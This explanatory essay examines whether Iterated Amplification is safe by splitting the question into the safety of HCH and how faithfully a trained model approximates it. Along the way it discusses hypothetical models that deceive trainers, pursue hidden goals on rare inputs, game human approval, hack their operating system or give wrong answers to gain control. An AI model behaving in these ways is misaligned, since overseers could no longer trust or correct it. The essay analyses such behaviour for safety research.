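# Is Iterated Amplification safe? Splitting the question into the safety of HCH and the fidelity of its approximation

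## What are Iterated Amplification and HCH?

Iterated Amplification is a proposal for training AI systems to do work that people can neither do nor check on their own. In each round, a human overseer answers questions with help from the current model, and a new model learns from those answers and becomes the helper in the next round. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, published the main paper on it with two colleagues in 2018. Two years earlier, he had described HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", an imaginary tree of people who each answer a question by putting further questions to copies of themselves. One version of the training is meant to approximate HCH. Nobody could run HCH in full, but people can reason about it, so in 2019 William Saunders proposed splitting the safety question into whether HCH would be safe and whether a trained model would stay close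 enough to HCH to inherit that safety.

Iterated Amplification starts from the problem of how to get a training signal, which is a measure of how well a learner is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by who or what can supply that signal. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But no program can score an answer to a question of economic policy, and no single person can take in enough of a large computer network to judge how well an AI is defending it. The paper calls such tasks "beyond human scale". Developers could wait to see how things turn out, but for the design of a transit system the paper puts the wait at ten years per data point. In practice they tend to use a proxy that is easy to measure, such as how satisfied users report being. The proxy may track real benefit well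 enough until a capable system optimises it, at which point manipulating users into giving high ratings becomes a good strategy.

### The training loop

Amplification combines a human overseer, H, with the model after round n, A_n, into a composite system, Amplify(H, A_n). H receives a question, thinks of a subquestion that would help, sends it to a copy of A_n and reads the reply. H does this a few times, using an independent copy for each subquestion, and then answers the original question. The composite takes more time and compute than A_n alone, but it should also give better answers if H coordinates the copies sensibly.

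Distillation then trains a single model to do in one call what the composite did in many:

A_(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A_n))

A_(n+1) takes the place of A_n as helper, and the next round begins. H stays the same person throughout, and only the helper improves. To get started, H works alone, so that A_0 = Distill(H). (In the 2018 paper the model begins by answering at random. H gets nothing useful from it, answers whatever is easy enough to answer unaided, and the model learns those easy answers first, which comes to much the same thing.)

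The scheme resembles AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero uses a neural network to guide a slow search over possible moves, then trains the network to predict what the search would choose. The search corresponds to amplification. Christiano and colleagues stress that the rules of Go determine who won, whereas Iterated Amplification has no outside score. Only the way H splits questions and combines the replies defines a good answer, so a human has to be in the loop.

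The amplified system needs only to be somewhat better than the model alone. If ten copies working together do "10% better" than one, the next model can learn from them. The training questions must also cover every subquestion that H might pass to the model, because the model can't help with subquestions it hasn't been trained to answer.

To save the human's time, the 2018 paper adds a second model, H′, which learns to predict H's decisions about which subquestion to ask next and what to conclude from the replies. H′ then stands in for H while the training answers are generated. The experiments used a hand-written algorithm as H, instead of a human, on five toy problems. OpenAI explained that a real human would have introduced complications and that it planned to try one later. The method learned all five tasks, at worst modestly slower than a model trained directly on the correct answers.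 It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the hand-written H per task, while direct training used tens of millions of labelled examples. These results show that the loop can run stably without an outside score. They don't show whether people can split up real problems, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

In his sequence of posts *Iterated Amplification*, Christiano treats the scheme as an outline that can be filled in with different methods of amplification, reward learning and robustness. Claims about its safety therefore depend on which methods are used.

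### HCH and its depth-limited versions

*Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) gives Christiano's definition of HCH, which he first posted in January 2016. In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano offered this as the best way he knew to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but added that it had plenty of problems.

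The definition refers to itself, and that leaves room for trouble. If Hugh forwards every question unchanged, the result is an endless tower in which nobody does any work. If he answers what he can and splits what he cannot into simpler parts, answers flow back up and the process ends, as a commenter named Vaniver pointed out beneath the post. (Where the questions never bottom out, the definition may also have more than one solution.) The remedy for present purposes is to cut the tree off at a fixed depth:

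HCH_0 = H alone

HCH_n = Amplify(H, HCH_(n-1))

HCH_0 is a person answering unaided. HCH_1 is a person who may consult people answering unaided, and every further level adds one more layer of consultation.

If distillation is perfect, these depth-limited trees match the models in the training loop. Distillation is perfect when each new model gives the same answer as its overseer to every question or, where the overseer's answers vary, gives the same answers with the same probabilities. A_0 copies H alone, so A_0 matches HCH_0. Now suppose that A_(n-1) matches HCH_(n-1). H learns about a helper only through its replies, so H acts the same way with either one. Amplify(H, A_(n-1)) therefore behaves just like Amplify(H, HCH_(n-1)), which is HCH_n by definition. A_n is a perfect copy of Amplify(H, A_(n-1)), so it matches HCH_n too. By induction, this holds at every round.

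The match between the trained model and HCH is only in their answers. Each round of training has one real layer of consultation, in which H calls the model. The model stands in for the deeper layers, having learned to reproduce their results. The finished model has no tree inside it. Christiano and colleagues say that the model generally won't work through problems the way the training process does, and they see this as an advantage because solving a problem piece by piece is often much less efficient than treating it whole.

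Rafael Harth, another commenter on Christiano's post, observed that HCH is a family of schemes, with one for each choice of human and of how long each human gets to think. (In the ideal version, time spent waiting for a reply doesn't count.) We can only guess how much a given scheme could do. Asked about a tree with ten levels, in which each person has a day and can ask ten questions, Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, but conceded that most people were less optimistic. A tree of that size contains more than a billion person-days of work.

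### An example: adding eight numbers

Suppose H can add two numbers but no more, and knows how to cut a list in half. Someone asks for the sum of 3, 8, 5, 1, 9, 2, 6 and 4.

In HCH_2, the person at the top splits the list in half and asks two helpers for the sum of 3, 8, 5 and 1 and the sum of 9, 2, 6 and 4. Neither helper can add four numbers, so each splits their list again and asks two more people. The four people at the bottom each add a pair and send up 11, 6, 11 and 10. The two in the middle add what they receive and report 17 and 21. The person at the top adds those and answers 38. That makes three levels and seven people, each of whom has done one addition.

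Training reaches the same answer without gathering seven people. In the first round, A_0 learns to add two numbers by copying H. In the second, H splits each list of four numbers in half, calls A_0 on each half and adds the results, and A_1 learns to give the total in one call. In the third, H does the same with lists of eight, using A_1 instead of A_0, and A_2 learns from the results.

| Model | Learns from | Numbers it can sum in one call | Tree it matches | People in that tree |
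|---|---|---|---|---|
| A_0 | H alone | 2 | HCH_0 | 1 |
| A_1 | H with calls to A_0 | 4 | HCH_1 | 3 |
| A_2 | H with calls to A_1 | 8 | HCH_2 | 7 |

In general, HCH_n sums 2^(n+1) numbers with 2^(n+1) − 1 people. At n = 19 that is more than a million people, while each training answer still takes one human and two model calls. One of the five toy problems in the 2018 paper has nearly the same structure. The task is to sum a function over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern with some digits left open. H fills the first open digit with 0, then with 1, asks the model for each total, and adds the two.

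Addition is an easy case because the split is obvious, the parts are independent, and anyone with a calculator can check the result. The tasks that motivated the proposal have none of these features.

### Weak and strong HCH

The addition tree is an example of weak HCH, in which each helper receives one question, returns one answer, and is then gone. If the person at the top doubts the 17, they have to put a new question to a fresh copy, because they can't ask the helper who produced it how they got it.

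In strong HCH, a person can have a conversation with a helper. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a survey by Ought, a non-profit that studied how to split up thinking among many people, credits Christiano's post "Strong HCH" with the idea that a person can hold a pointer to a helper. The person at the top can use the pointer to send that helper a follow-up question, or pass it on so that a third person can question the same helper. Each message leaves the old version of the helper intact and creates a new one that remembers the exchange, so one can go back and take the conversation in a different direction. Looser summaries describe strong HCH as people who talk to each other directly and share a memory. Christiano came to use plain "HCH" for the strong version, but many other writers use it for the weak one.

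Ought treats pointers to data as a separate device, though people often bundle the two. Pointers matter when there is too much material for one person to read. A list of eight numbers fits into a question, but a list of a million is too long to read out to the person at the top. With pointers, that person can refer to "the first half of this list" without ever looking at the list.

Complexity theory, which classes problems by the resources needed to solve them, can address how much the richer communication adds in principle. Evan Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) argues that training towards weak HCH can reach EXP, the problems solvable in time that grows exponentially with the length of the question, and that strong HCH reaches R, every problem that some program can settle in finite time. The proofs are heavily idealised. They assume that H can do any computation that runs in polynomial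 time and that training finds its optimum, so they are better evidence of what each design rules out than of what a real system would achieve.

### Learning by imitation and learning by approval

Everything so far assumes imitative amplification, in which the new model learns to predict what the amplified overseer would answer. Given the list 3, 8, 5, 1, the overseer says 17, so A_1 learns to say 17. Christiano wrote the corresponding ideal as HCHᴾ, which is a prediction algorithm P's guess at what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. He warned against confusing it with P's direct prediction of HCH. The direct prediction would probably be more accurate, but HCHᴾ is easier to build because the training loop can record what a person says after consulting the current model, while nobody can record what HCH says.

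In approval-based amplification, the new model proposes an answer and the amplified overseer scores it. For example, A_1 offers 17, H checks it with the help of A_0, and training pushes A_1 towards whatever scores best. The ideal here is max-HCH, the output of a learner that maximises the evaluation of a human who can consult max-HCH. For sums, imitation and approval lead to the same answer, since the answer H would give is also the one H would rate highest. They can lead to different answers for a question such as which of two transit plans is better, because a maximiser gives whatever answer the overseer would rate highest, not the one the overseer would have given. That answer may be one that no member of the tree would have thought of, and it could be better or worse. Perfect approval-based training therefore does not yield HCH_n, and the induction above does not cover it.

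Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, another version of Christiano's text, says that training the model on scores given by HCH itself would be much more likely to produce good actions than max-HCH, but no one can supply those scores.

Approval is attractive because it may produce more capable systems. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCH could probably make full use of the underlying learning algorithm, while HCHᴾ probably could not. The 2018 experiments used imitation, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead learn a reward from the amplified overseer and train the model to maximise it. A safety argument that holds only for imitation may therefore not cover the systems that people would most want to build.

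### Corrigibility and benign failure

Safety in this debate has to allow for some errors, because neither a tree of people nor a model trained to match it will always be right. A benign failure is a mistake a system makes while trying to do what its overseer wants. If A_1 returns 16 where it should have returned 17, the failure is benign if A_1 simply slipped, but not if it gave a wrong total so that H would hand over more control, even though H sees the same answer in both cases.

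A system is corrigible when it tries to help its overseer stay informed and in control, and is cautious about whether it is succeeding. The forum post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* defines corrigibility more briefly as "being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control", but warns that its use of the word differs somewhat from Christiano's. If a corrigible A_1 were unsure whether it had read the list correctly, it would tell H and leave the decision to H. Corrigibility describes what a system is trying to do and doesn't guarantee skill. Even a benign failure can be a disaster if the system is in charge of something where a single bad answer could be catastrophic.

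## What does the split claim, and when would it prove safety?

Saunders published the split on 9 February 2019, in a forum post called *HCH is not just Mechanical Turk*. He asks whether HCH is safe and, if it is, whether Iterated Amplification will "approximate the behaviour of HCH in a way that is also safe". Most of the post concerns the first question, particularly who the human in HCH is supposed to be. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post in his Alignment Newsletter, described the policy followed by the human at the base of HCH as a free parameter.

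Saunders didn't set the split out as a formal argument, but it is easy to turn into one:

1. HCH would be safe. (HCH safety)
2. The trained model stays close enough to HCH, in every respect on which HCH's safety depends. (Approximation fidelity)
3. Therefore the trained model is safe.

If "in a way that is also safe" in the second premise just means that the model approximates HCH and is safe, then the conclusion follows from that premise alone, and the first premise is unnecessary. It matters only if someone could check whether the model is "close enough" to HCH without already knowing that the model is safe.

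A trained model could also be safe even if one of the premises were false. If HCH were unsafe, the model might still be harmless, perhaps because it was too weak to reproduce the clever answers that made HCH dangerous. A model that refused every question would be a terrible approximation of HCH but would rarely hurt anyone. So an objection to either premise removes this reason for confidence without showing that the model is dangerous.

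A safety argument also has to cover the right version of HCH. With perfect distillation, the model after n rounds matches HCH_n, so someone who trains for ten rounds needs HCH_10 to be safe, and an argument about HCH_2 may not help them. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that imitative amplification reaches full HCH only in the limit of a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Any real system will fall short of this limit, so an argument that relies on the safety of full HCH must still hold when the system only approximates it.

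### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger uses a similar pair of questions to assess proposals for building advanced AI. The first, outer alignment, is whether we would like a model that really was trying to do well on the training objective. The second, inner alignment, is whether training will produce such a model.

Hubinger sharpens the first question by asking whether a loss function is outer aligned at optimum. A loss function L gives each model M a number for how badly it does, and L is outer aligned at optimum if every M that achieves the lowest possible loss is at least trying to do what we want. Nobody will ever train a perfect model, but Hubinger considers them because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what we want once somebody optimises it hard, as in the user satisfaction example above. If we know that the best-scoring models are all fine, then at least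 the measure still tracks our goal at the extreme. Hubinger concedes that a model can still go wrong before reaching the optimum, by pursuing a stand-in for the objective or by deceiving its trainers.

In imitative amplification, HCH scores perfectly, so the loss is outer aligned at optimum exactly when HCH is aligned. Whether HCH is aligned is close to Saunders's first question. Hubinger considers this the main advantage of imitation, because we can reason about the parts of a tree of people. Approval-based amplification leads to max-HCH instead. Hubinger thinks max-HCH is unsafe if human approval can be gamed, and that people already game it all the time. Applying Saunders's split to approval-based training therefore requires replacing HCH with max-HCH in both premises.

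The second halves of the two splits are less alike. Suppose A_2, the model that learned to sum eight numbers, is trying to give the total its overseer would give but often makes mistakes when the numbers are long. Its inner alignment is fine but its fidelity is poor, because fidelity covers anything that could make the model differ from HCH, including lack of skill, while inner alignment covers only what the model is trying to do.

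One commenter asked Hubinger why his definition says "trying", since a literally optimal model ought to succeed. He answered that HCH, the optimum of imitative amplification, still makes mistakes, and that he wanted a definition under which it could count as aligned despite them. So if a loss function is outer aligned at optimum, and training produces a model that pursues it, we can conclude at most that the model's failures will be benign. Anyone who calls Iterated Amplification "safe" on these grounds should say that they mean only this.

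Some people object to dividing the problem this way. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* criticises the strategy of first capturing what we want in a loss function and then getting an AI to care only about optimising it. It argues that we don't need an objective that is safe for a clever agent to optimise directly, and that finding one "seems harder than the entire actual AI alignment problem". If that is right, it is a reason to look for an easier route to safety, but it doesn't affect the logic of Saunders's argument, because two premises can entail a conclusion even if they are needlessly hard to establish.

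### From a person thinking for a long time to HCH

Shah prefers to split the question into three steps. He finds it easiest to think first about the benefits of a human thinking for a long time, then about whether HCH gets the same benefits, and then about whether Iterated Amplification gets the same benefits as HCH. The last step corresponds to approximation fidelity. The first two break down HCH safety and give a reason why someone might expect HCH to be good. We would often trust a sensible person's judgment more if they had years to think, and perhaps HCH could provide that judgment without the wait.

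In the same discussion, a defender of the idea used the example of buying a house. A buyer could consider hundreds of cities, dozens of neighbourhoods in each, and dozens of features of each neighbourhood. If there were 200 cities, 30 neighbourhoods per city and 30 features to check for each, that would make 180,000 small assessments. At ten minutes each, one person would need 30,000 hours, or about fifteen years of full-time work. Copies of that person could instead take one assessment each. Other copies would combine the results into a view of each neighbourhood, then compare neighbourhoods in pairs, keeping the better of each pair, until one was left.

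A critic objected that nobody in HCH thinks for long. HCH is "more like an infinite bureaucracy", in which each person thinks briefly and passes work down to underlings who do the same. The house example works because its parts are independent, as in the addition example. Shah replied that the comparison with a single long-lived thinker needn't be literally true. He thought the safety argument needs something more like the claim that a large team of copies of a non-expert could be as capable as an expert.

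That retreat is reasonable, but it gives up some of the trust we had when picturing one person thinking for years, because we imagine that person keeping the same values throughout. Knowing that a team matches an expert's ability doesn't give us the same assurance about its values. Another participant made nearly this point, saying that the long-thinking human carries "a presumption of alignment" that HCH doesn't automatically get, and that a real human who somehow lived for 10,000 years wouldn't get it either. So the middle link has to preserve the person's good intentions as well as their ability, and evidence that it preserves one isn't necessarily evidence that it preserves the other.

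### What "approximate" has to mean

The approximation premise can be made precise with some elementary probability. HCH may answer the same question differently on different occasions, as people do, so treat its answer to a question as a random draw from a set of possible answers, and do the same for the model. The total variation distance between the two is the largest gap between the probabilities that they assign to any set of answers:

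TV(M, HCH) = the maximum, over all sets of answers S, of |M(S) − HCH(S)|

M(S) is the probability that the model's answer falls in S. If HCH answers a question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and the model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, the distance is 0.1.

Now let U be the set of unsafe answers to a question, whatever they may be. Suppose that on every question HCH gives an unsafe answer with probability at most p, and that on every question the model lies within distance ε of HCH. U is one of the sets that the maximum ranges over, so the model's probability of landing in U can exceed HCH's by at most ε:

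M(U) ≤ HCH(U) + ε ≤ p + ε

Over T answers, the expected number of unsafe ones is therefore at most T(p + ε), where p comes from the HCH safety half of the split and ε from the approximation fidelity half. Using the bound doesn't require listing the unsafe answers in advance, which nobody could do for hard questions.

Suppose that p is one in ten million (10^-7) and ε is one in a million (10^-6).

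| Answers given (T) | Share of the bound due to HCH (Tp) | Share due to approximation (Tε) | Most unsafe answers to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

We should expect at most about 0.011 unsafe answers in ten thousand, and at most 11 in ten million. A perfectly safe HCH would lower the second bound only to 10, so with these numbers nearly all of the remaining work is on the approximation. Lowering the bound to 0.011 for ten million answers would require reducing p + ε by a factor of a thousand.

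The bound holds even if failures come in clusters, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent. But an expected value doesn't show how clustered the failures are. An expected 0.011 unsafe answers in ten thousand could mean a 1.1% chance of a single unsafe answer, or roughly a one-in-a-million chance that all ten thousand are unsafe. How bad either would be depends on what counts as unsafe. A 1.1% chance is excellent if the word covers rude or misleading remarks, but most people would want a much smaller number if it means a catastrophe.

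Safety doesn't require a small total variation distance. Suppose HCH always answers a sum with "17" and the model always answers "seventeen". The distance between them is 1, the largest possible, although the answers mean the same thing and both are harmless. We could instead count answers with the same meaning as one answer, or require only that the model be no more likely than HCH to give an unsafe answer. The second condition is the weakest that still gives the bound, but checking it requires knowing which answers are unsafe, which brings back the trap in premise 2.

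### Why a small average error is not enough

The bound requires ε to hold on every question, but training only gives a small average error over the training questions.

Suppose the model's average distance from HCH over the training questions is again one in a million. If a question makes up only one in ten million of the training questions, the model could give a completely different answer from HCH, at the maximum distance of 1, and add just 10^-7 to the average, a tenth of the total. In general, if the average error is δ and a question makes up a fraction f of the training questions, the error on that question can be as high as δ/f, up to the maximum of 1, so the average doesn't limit the error on any question rarer than δ. Someone who found such a question and asked it ten thousand times might get ten thousand unsafe answers, whereas under the earlier bound the expected number was at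 most 0.011.

If the questions people ask in use came from the same distribution as the training questions, the average would be enough, and the expected number of unsafe answers would be at most T(p + δ). But the distributions will probably differ, because attackers choose their questions and the most consequential questions tend to be unusual, such as whether to approve a design that nobody has tried before. A model with a hidden goal might also behave badly only on the questions that training rarely covered.

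The problem is worse for questions that never came up in training, because a model could score perfectly on a finite training set by memorising it and answer everything else arbitrarily. Hubinger says that developers must keep enlarging the training data for the optimum of imitative amplification to be exactly HCH, and he relies on inner alignment techniques to address the lack of good guarantees from finite data. In Saunders's split, this problem belongs to the second half, the fidelity of the approximation.

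Testing can't easily fill the gap either. To be 95% confident that a model answers one particular question unsafely less than once in a million times, a tester would need about three million answers to that question, none of them unsafe. Total variation distance from HCH is even harder to measure, because developers can compare each model only with its own overseer, who relies on the previous model and may pass on that model's errors.

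How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. In forum comments on corrigibility, Saunders distinguished between a system that causes harm through incompetence and one that picks an action because it is bad. He didn't think Iterated Amplification needed a worst-case guarantee against incompetence, since he considered that impossible for any reasoner with limited resources, and he expected good performance there only on average. He thought it did need a worst-case guarantee against deliberate harm, so that no input would trigger it. A bound on average error may therefore be enough for incompetent mistakes, provided the stakes of each are low, but for deliberate harm the bound has to hold on every question, and training doesn't provide such a bound.

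### The right answers from a harmful computation

A commenter called Ofer showed that a model can do harm while producing an answer, which is missed when safety is treated as a property of answers, as it has been so far. For any model that scores perfectly on a loss function, we can imagine a second model that gives the same answers, but first hacks the operating system or commits what he called "mind crimes" (roughly, creating simulated minds and mistreating them) whenever it runs. The second model also scores perfectly, because the loss function depends only on answers. Ofer concluded that no loss function is outer aligned at optimum, except those on which no model performs optimally.

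The p + ε bound does not rule out the same example. If HCH is perfectly safe (p = 0) and the model's answers match HCH's exactly (ε = 0), the expected number of unsafe answers is zero, but the model has still broken into the computer it runs on.

Asked whether his definition looked only at a model's inputs and outputs, Hubinger replied that he would count all possible input and output channels. Tampering with the operating system would then count as an output, so the hacking model would no longer match HCH. This seems right, but it makes the approximation premise harder to establish, because the developers have to check every way the model can affect its surroundings, and the training loss compares only the answers. It also doesn't obviously help with the mistreated simulations, which might leave no trace on any channel. Ofer later added that his conclusion may fail if the loss can depend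 on something besides the output. The loss might, for example, include a regularisation term, which is a penalty that favours, say, simpler models. A heavy enough penalty might stop training from producing a model with the extra harmful behaviour, though nobody in the exchange worked out what that penalty would have to be.

Ofer's model is contrived. There's no obvious reason a model that imitates a human's answers would also hack something, and the example isn't evidence that real training would produce such a model. But it does show that premise 1 must require more than that HCH's answers are safe, and premise 2 more than that the model's answers are close to HCH's. The model has no tree inside it, so even if every person in HCH would think only harmless thoughts, we couldn't infer anything from that about what the model does while it computes.

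### A safe HCH that can only do arithmetic

The other limit is almost the reverse, since both premises are true but the conclusion is worthless. It came up when Hubinger was defending HCH against the worry that its members might run arbitrary computer programs, with unpredictable results. He said that one can instruct them not to. If the tree then can't do very much, that is a complaint about its competitiveness (whether it is good enough to use in place of other AI systems), not its alignment.

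Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on Christiano's proposals, replied that this makes alignment far too easy. If competitiveness doesn't count, one could instruct the people in HCH to answer only simple arithmetic questions. That HCH would be safe, and a model could approximate it very closely, so by Saunders's argument the model would be safe too, but it could only do simple arithmetic. Wei Dai concluded that it is meaningless to claim HCH is aligned without specifying some level of competitiveness.

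Hubinger accepted the point and said he meant that if you take actual humans and give them careful instructions, the resulting HCH is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. He still preferred to talk about HCH for a specific human rather than for a specific level of competitiveness, because nobody knows what strange things might be needed to reach a given level.

The two positions are more compatible than the exchange suggests. Hubinger is right that we need to know who the human is before we can assess HCH. Hubinger's overview says that HCH's alignment probably depends heavily on the specific humans and the policy they follow. But the choice of human also determines what the tree can do, and Wei Dai's example shows why we have to assess that too. The overview gives the extreme case of a proposal to "do nothing", which is quite safe in itself but reduces no risk that we would otherwise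 face. A useful safety claim must therefore specify a human, with their training and instructions, and a range of useful tasks that the resulting tree can handle. Both premises must hold for the same human and tasks. If the developers find the tree too weak and let its members run programs, they have changed the human policy and need a new argument that HCH is safe.

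## Would a tree of well-meaning humans be safe?

In a forum post defending imitative amplification, Hubinger argued that HCH "is just a bunch of humans after all", so there is a strong case that it is aligned if you can instruct those humans not to do things like run arbitrary computer programs. He stated this position more than he proved it, calling the full question complicated and asking readers who disagreed to grant him the claim for the rest of the post.

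There are some reasons to think a tree of well-meaning humans would be safe. A decent person asked about a transit plan won't secretly try to seize the power grid, and every message in the tree is in ordinary language that somebody else could read. Another forum commenter added that if people can solve AI alignment at all, a big enough tree of faithfully copied researchers should find the same solution.

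One reader of Hubinger's post replied that human society is also made up of humans, yet it often does things that no single intelligent person would choose. HCH also differs from a community of researchers in ways that could make it worse. Its members are all copies of one person, with the same blind spots. A member can pass on only what fits in a message, while a researcher can remember the previous day's work. The members also might not be people. In *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, Zhu (2018) tells readers to picture a corrigible assistant in each position in the tree instead of a human.

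### Good people, bad results

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a long critique of Christiano's approach in 2018, and Christiano replied point by point. Yudkowsky began with a premise he expected Christiano to share, that a system of aligned parts can still produce unaligned results.

Yudkowsky borrowed an example from the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, and the replies he passes out are in good Chinese. Searle argued that the room doesn't understand Chinese because nothing in it does. Yudkowsky argued that the room as a whole can understand Chinese although the man doesn't, and that for the same reason the man can't influence the replies. If one of them is an order for dinner, his own taste in food has no effect on it.

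Christiano described to Yudkowsky a tree of people who live for one day each and pass one another's phone numbers around, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and proposed a test in which the members start the day knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by evening, and have to invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He picked this method because he thought no everyday metaphor could explain it well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. Nobody in the tree lives long enough to learn calculus, so he argued that if the tree succeeds, its members must be carrying out steps of something they don't understand.

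In such a tree, one person might receive two columns of numbers, multiply them pair by pair and add up the results. Another might compare two totals and report the smaller. A third might subtract a hundredth of one list from another. Each task is harmless and each answer is correct, but together these people are training a neural network, and none of them knows what it is for. Yudkowsky added that it wouldn't help to let them break the rules whenever their conscience told them to, because they can't tell whether the method is being used for good or evil.

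Once the tree is doing something that none of its members can follow, their good character gives us no reason to think it won't do harm, though this doesn't show that it would. Yudkowsky was happier with a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, which he thought "could do nice things", because its members would have time to understand their own projects.

In Zhu's counterexample, someone asks a group of aligned agents to increase YouTube's revenue. Some of them suggest increasing the number of views, since more views usually bring in more advertising money. Others are given the task of increasing views without being told that the purpose is revenue, and they do it by counting each view three times, which leaves revenue unchanged.

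Everyone here understands their own task, but the reason for doing it gets lost. That can easily happen in weak HCH, where a helper sees only the question they receive. The person asking could attach the reason to every subquestion, but then a helper ten levels down would have ten levels of reasons to read. In strong HCH, the helper could ask what the views are for, if they thought the answer might matter.

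Zhu mentions two techniques that Christiano considers important for keeping a group of agents aligned. Security amplification shrinks the set of questions that could make the group behave unpredictably. Reliability amplification combines agents that are right most of the time into a group that is right nearly all of the time. If each agent is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time with three agents and about 94% with five. In the YouTube case the mistakes are not independent, because every copy who gets the question about views lacks the same fact about revenue. The copies will tend to make the same mistake, and the majority vote will then be wrong too.

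Christiano never claimed that a system is aligned just because its parts are. He told Yudkowsky that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, where optimisation means searching for whatever scores best on some measure, and isn't something that "magically happens". He planned to start with weak agents that do no problematic optimisation inside, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without adding any, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation between them, and said that if they do, "we're back to square one".

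So in his version, HCH is safe only if its members mean well and can divide up work without any of them, knowingly or not, setting off a search for something the user wouldn't want. Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether people can split hard thinking in this way, and he hoped to settle that with experiments on simple tasks.

### Three pictures of the human in HCH

Saunders thought people who trust HCH because it contains humans may be picturing the wrong humans. He described three versions of the tree, each with a different reason for trusting it.

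In the Mechanical Turk version, a hired worker called Bob sees one question, thinks for a short time, sends subquestions to other workers and combines their replies. This version relies on Bob for its safety. He means well, has human concepts and writes in a language that others can monitor, so the tree's reasoning may stay close to human reasoning and values. Evidence for this would come from studying people like Bob, including how they treat odd requests and whether monitors catch them when they go wrong. But Yudkowsky's number-multipliers would pass every such test. Saunders thought that this version might be safer than a computation with no humans in it, but he would find it hard to trust as it grew, because at some point it might hand control to an unsafe computational process, on purpose or by accident.

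In the Lookup Table version, a call to a table replaces Bob as the "human" in HCH. Alice leads a team of AI safety researchers who write 100 million questions that they claim cover all human reasoning. For each one, they write the subquestions to ask and simple code that combines the replies. (At ten minutes a question, that is more than 8,000 years of full-time work, which a very large project could perhaps manage.) Safety now depends on whether Alice's team wrote good rules, rather than on anyone's kindness. To argue that the rules are good, Saunders would point to the team's expertise, to proofs about the system and to demonstrations of it working. Because the table is fixed, reviewers can read every entry before anyone uses it. They would still have to show that entries which look fine individually do no harm in combination.

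In the Overseer's Manual version, Alice's team writes a manual on how to split up questions corrigibly, and Bob studies and applies it while the team monitors his work. The team needs Bob because the full table would be too long to write. Saunders compares him to a translator. Nobody could list a German translation for every ten-word English sentence, since even a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 ten-word strings, but people can learn to translate any sentence you give them. Safety comes from the team's preparation, which includes predicting how Bob will behave once he has read the manual. The same kinds of evidence apply as for the table, along with many experiments to learn what strategies people like Bob use when they try to split up tasks.

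Saunders concluded that the Mechanical Turk version leaves out the design work that Alice's team does, the part most likely to make HCH safe. He left open how much of that work is necessary.

A commenter asked whether, if Bob only unpacks rules that Alice's team wrote, we are back to relying on researchers to notice and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning in advance. Daniel Dewey, another writer on AI safety, had preferred Christiano's approach to MIRI's more formal research because the AI would instead learn to reason in ways that humans endorse.

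"Yeah, to some extent," Saunders replied. The table needs a way to resolve every mistake, which could take a lot of work. Bob can do a little better because he can notice a typo in a question and answer it anyway, but he can notice much less under low-bandwidth oversight, where each person in the tree sees only small, restricted inputs. Saunders still expected the task to be easier than MIRI's, because the table would probably be much longer than a formal theory of reasoning and so leave room for redundancy. The team could add a version of every question with typos in it, or a thousand sanity checks to flag errors. He admitted that they would still need to correct every way the reasoning could fail.

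Another commenter compared the table and the manual to "good old-fashioned AI", in which programmers wrote the rules by hand, and said that HCH hadn't made the problem much smaller. Saunders agreed that the presence of humans isn't enough and that HCH needs a broader explanation of why the whole computation is safe. He thought HCH might make it easier to specify a safe set of rules, but found this hard to argue rigorously without an actual specification.

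Wei Dai pressed the same point when Saunders suggested that AI researchers could train the people in the tree to spot ambiguous requests. If those people work only on small inputs and follow detailed training, they are "human transistors", so why not program the rules into a computer? Christiano gave two reasons. A person has more expressive power than hand-written code, even with small inputs. More importantly, the rules might be safe but absurdly slow, and Iterated Amplification could train a fast model to approximate them. Wei Dai replied that the scheme then wouldn't need a human overseer at all. Christiano accepted this and put the chance of that outcome at about 50%, if Iterated Amplification works.

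Hubinger's brief mention of instructing the humans therefore leaves out a lot of work. Saunders told him that the tree would also need instructions not to search through possible texts for the one that wins the most approval. He warned that writing such restrictions while keeping the system highly capable could take significant further alignment research. If Saunders is right, we can't judge whether HCH is safe without reading the full instructions, which nobody has written.

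### Corrigibility as the thing to preserve

Christiano's alternative is to give the tree a property that repairs itself. Zhu introduces it with a familiar worry about delegation. You ask a well-meaning assistant to make sure things are going as planned, that assistant asks another, and a hundred assistants later somebody is working hard on a badly distorted version of what you wanted.

Some simple arithmetic shows how bad this could get. Suppose each handover distorts the purpose with probability q, and a helper who receives a distorted purpose notices and repairs it with probability r. If d is the chance that the purpose is distorted at one level, the chance at the next is

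d′ = d(1 − r) + (1 − d)q

If q is 1% and helpers repair nothing, the purpose has a 63% chance of being wrong after a hundred levels, and that chance, d, keeps rising with depth. If helpers repair half of the distortions that reach them, d settles at q/(q + r), which is about 2%, however deep the tree goes. In a deep tree, modest repair at every level helps more than great care at the top.

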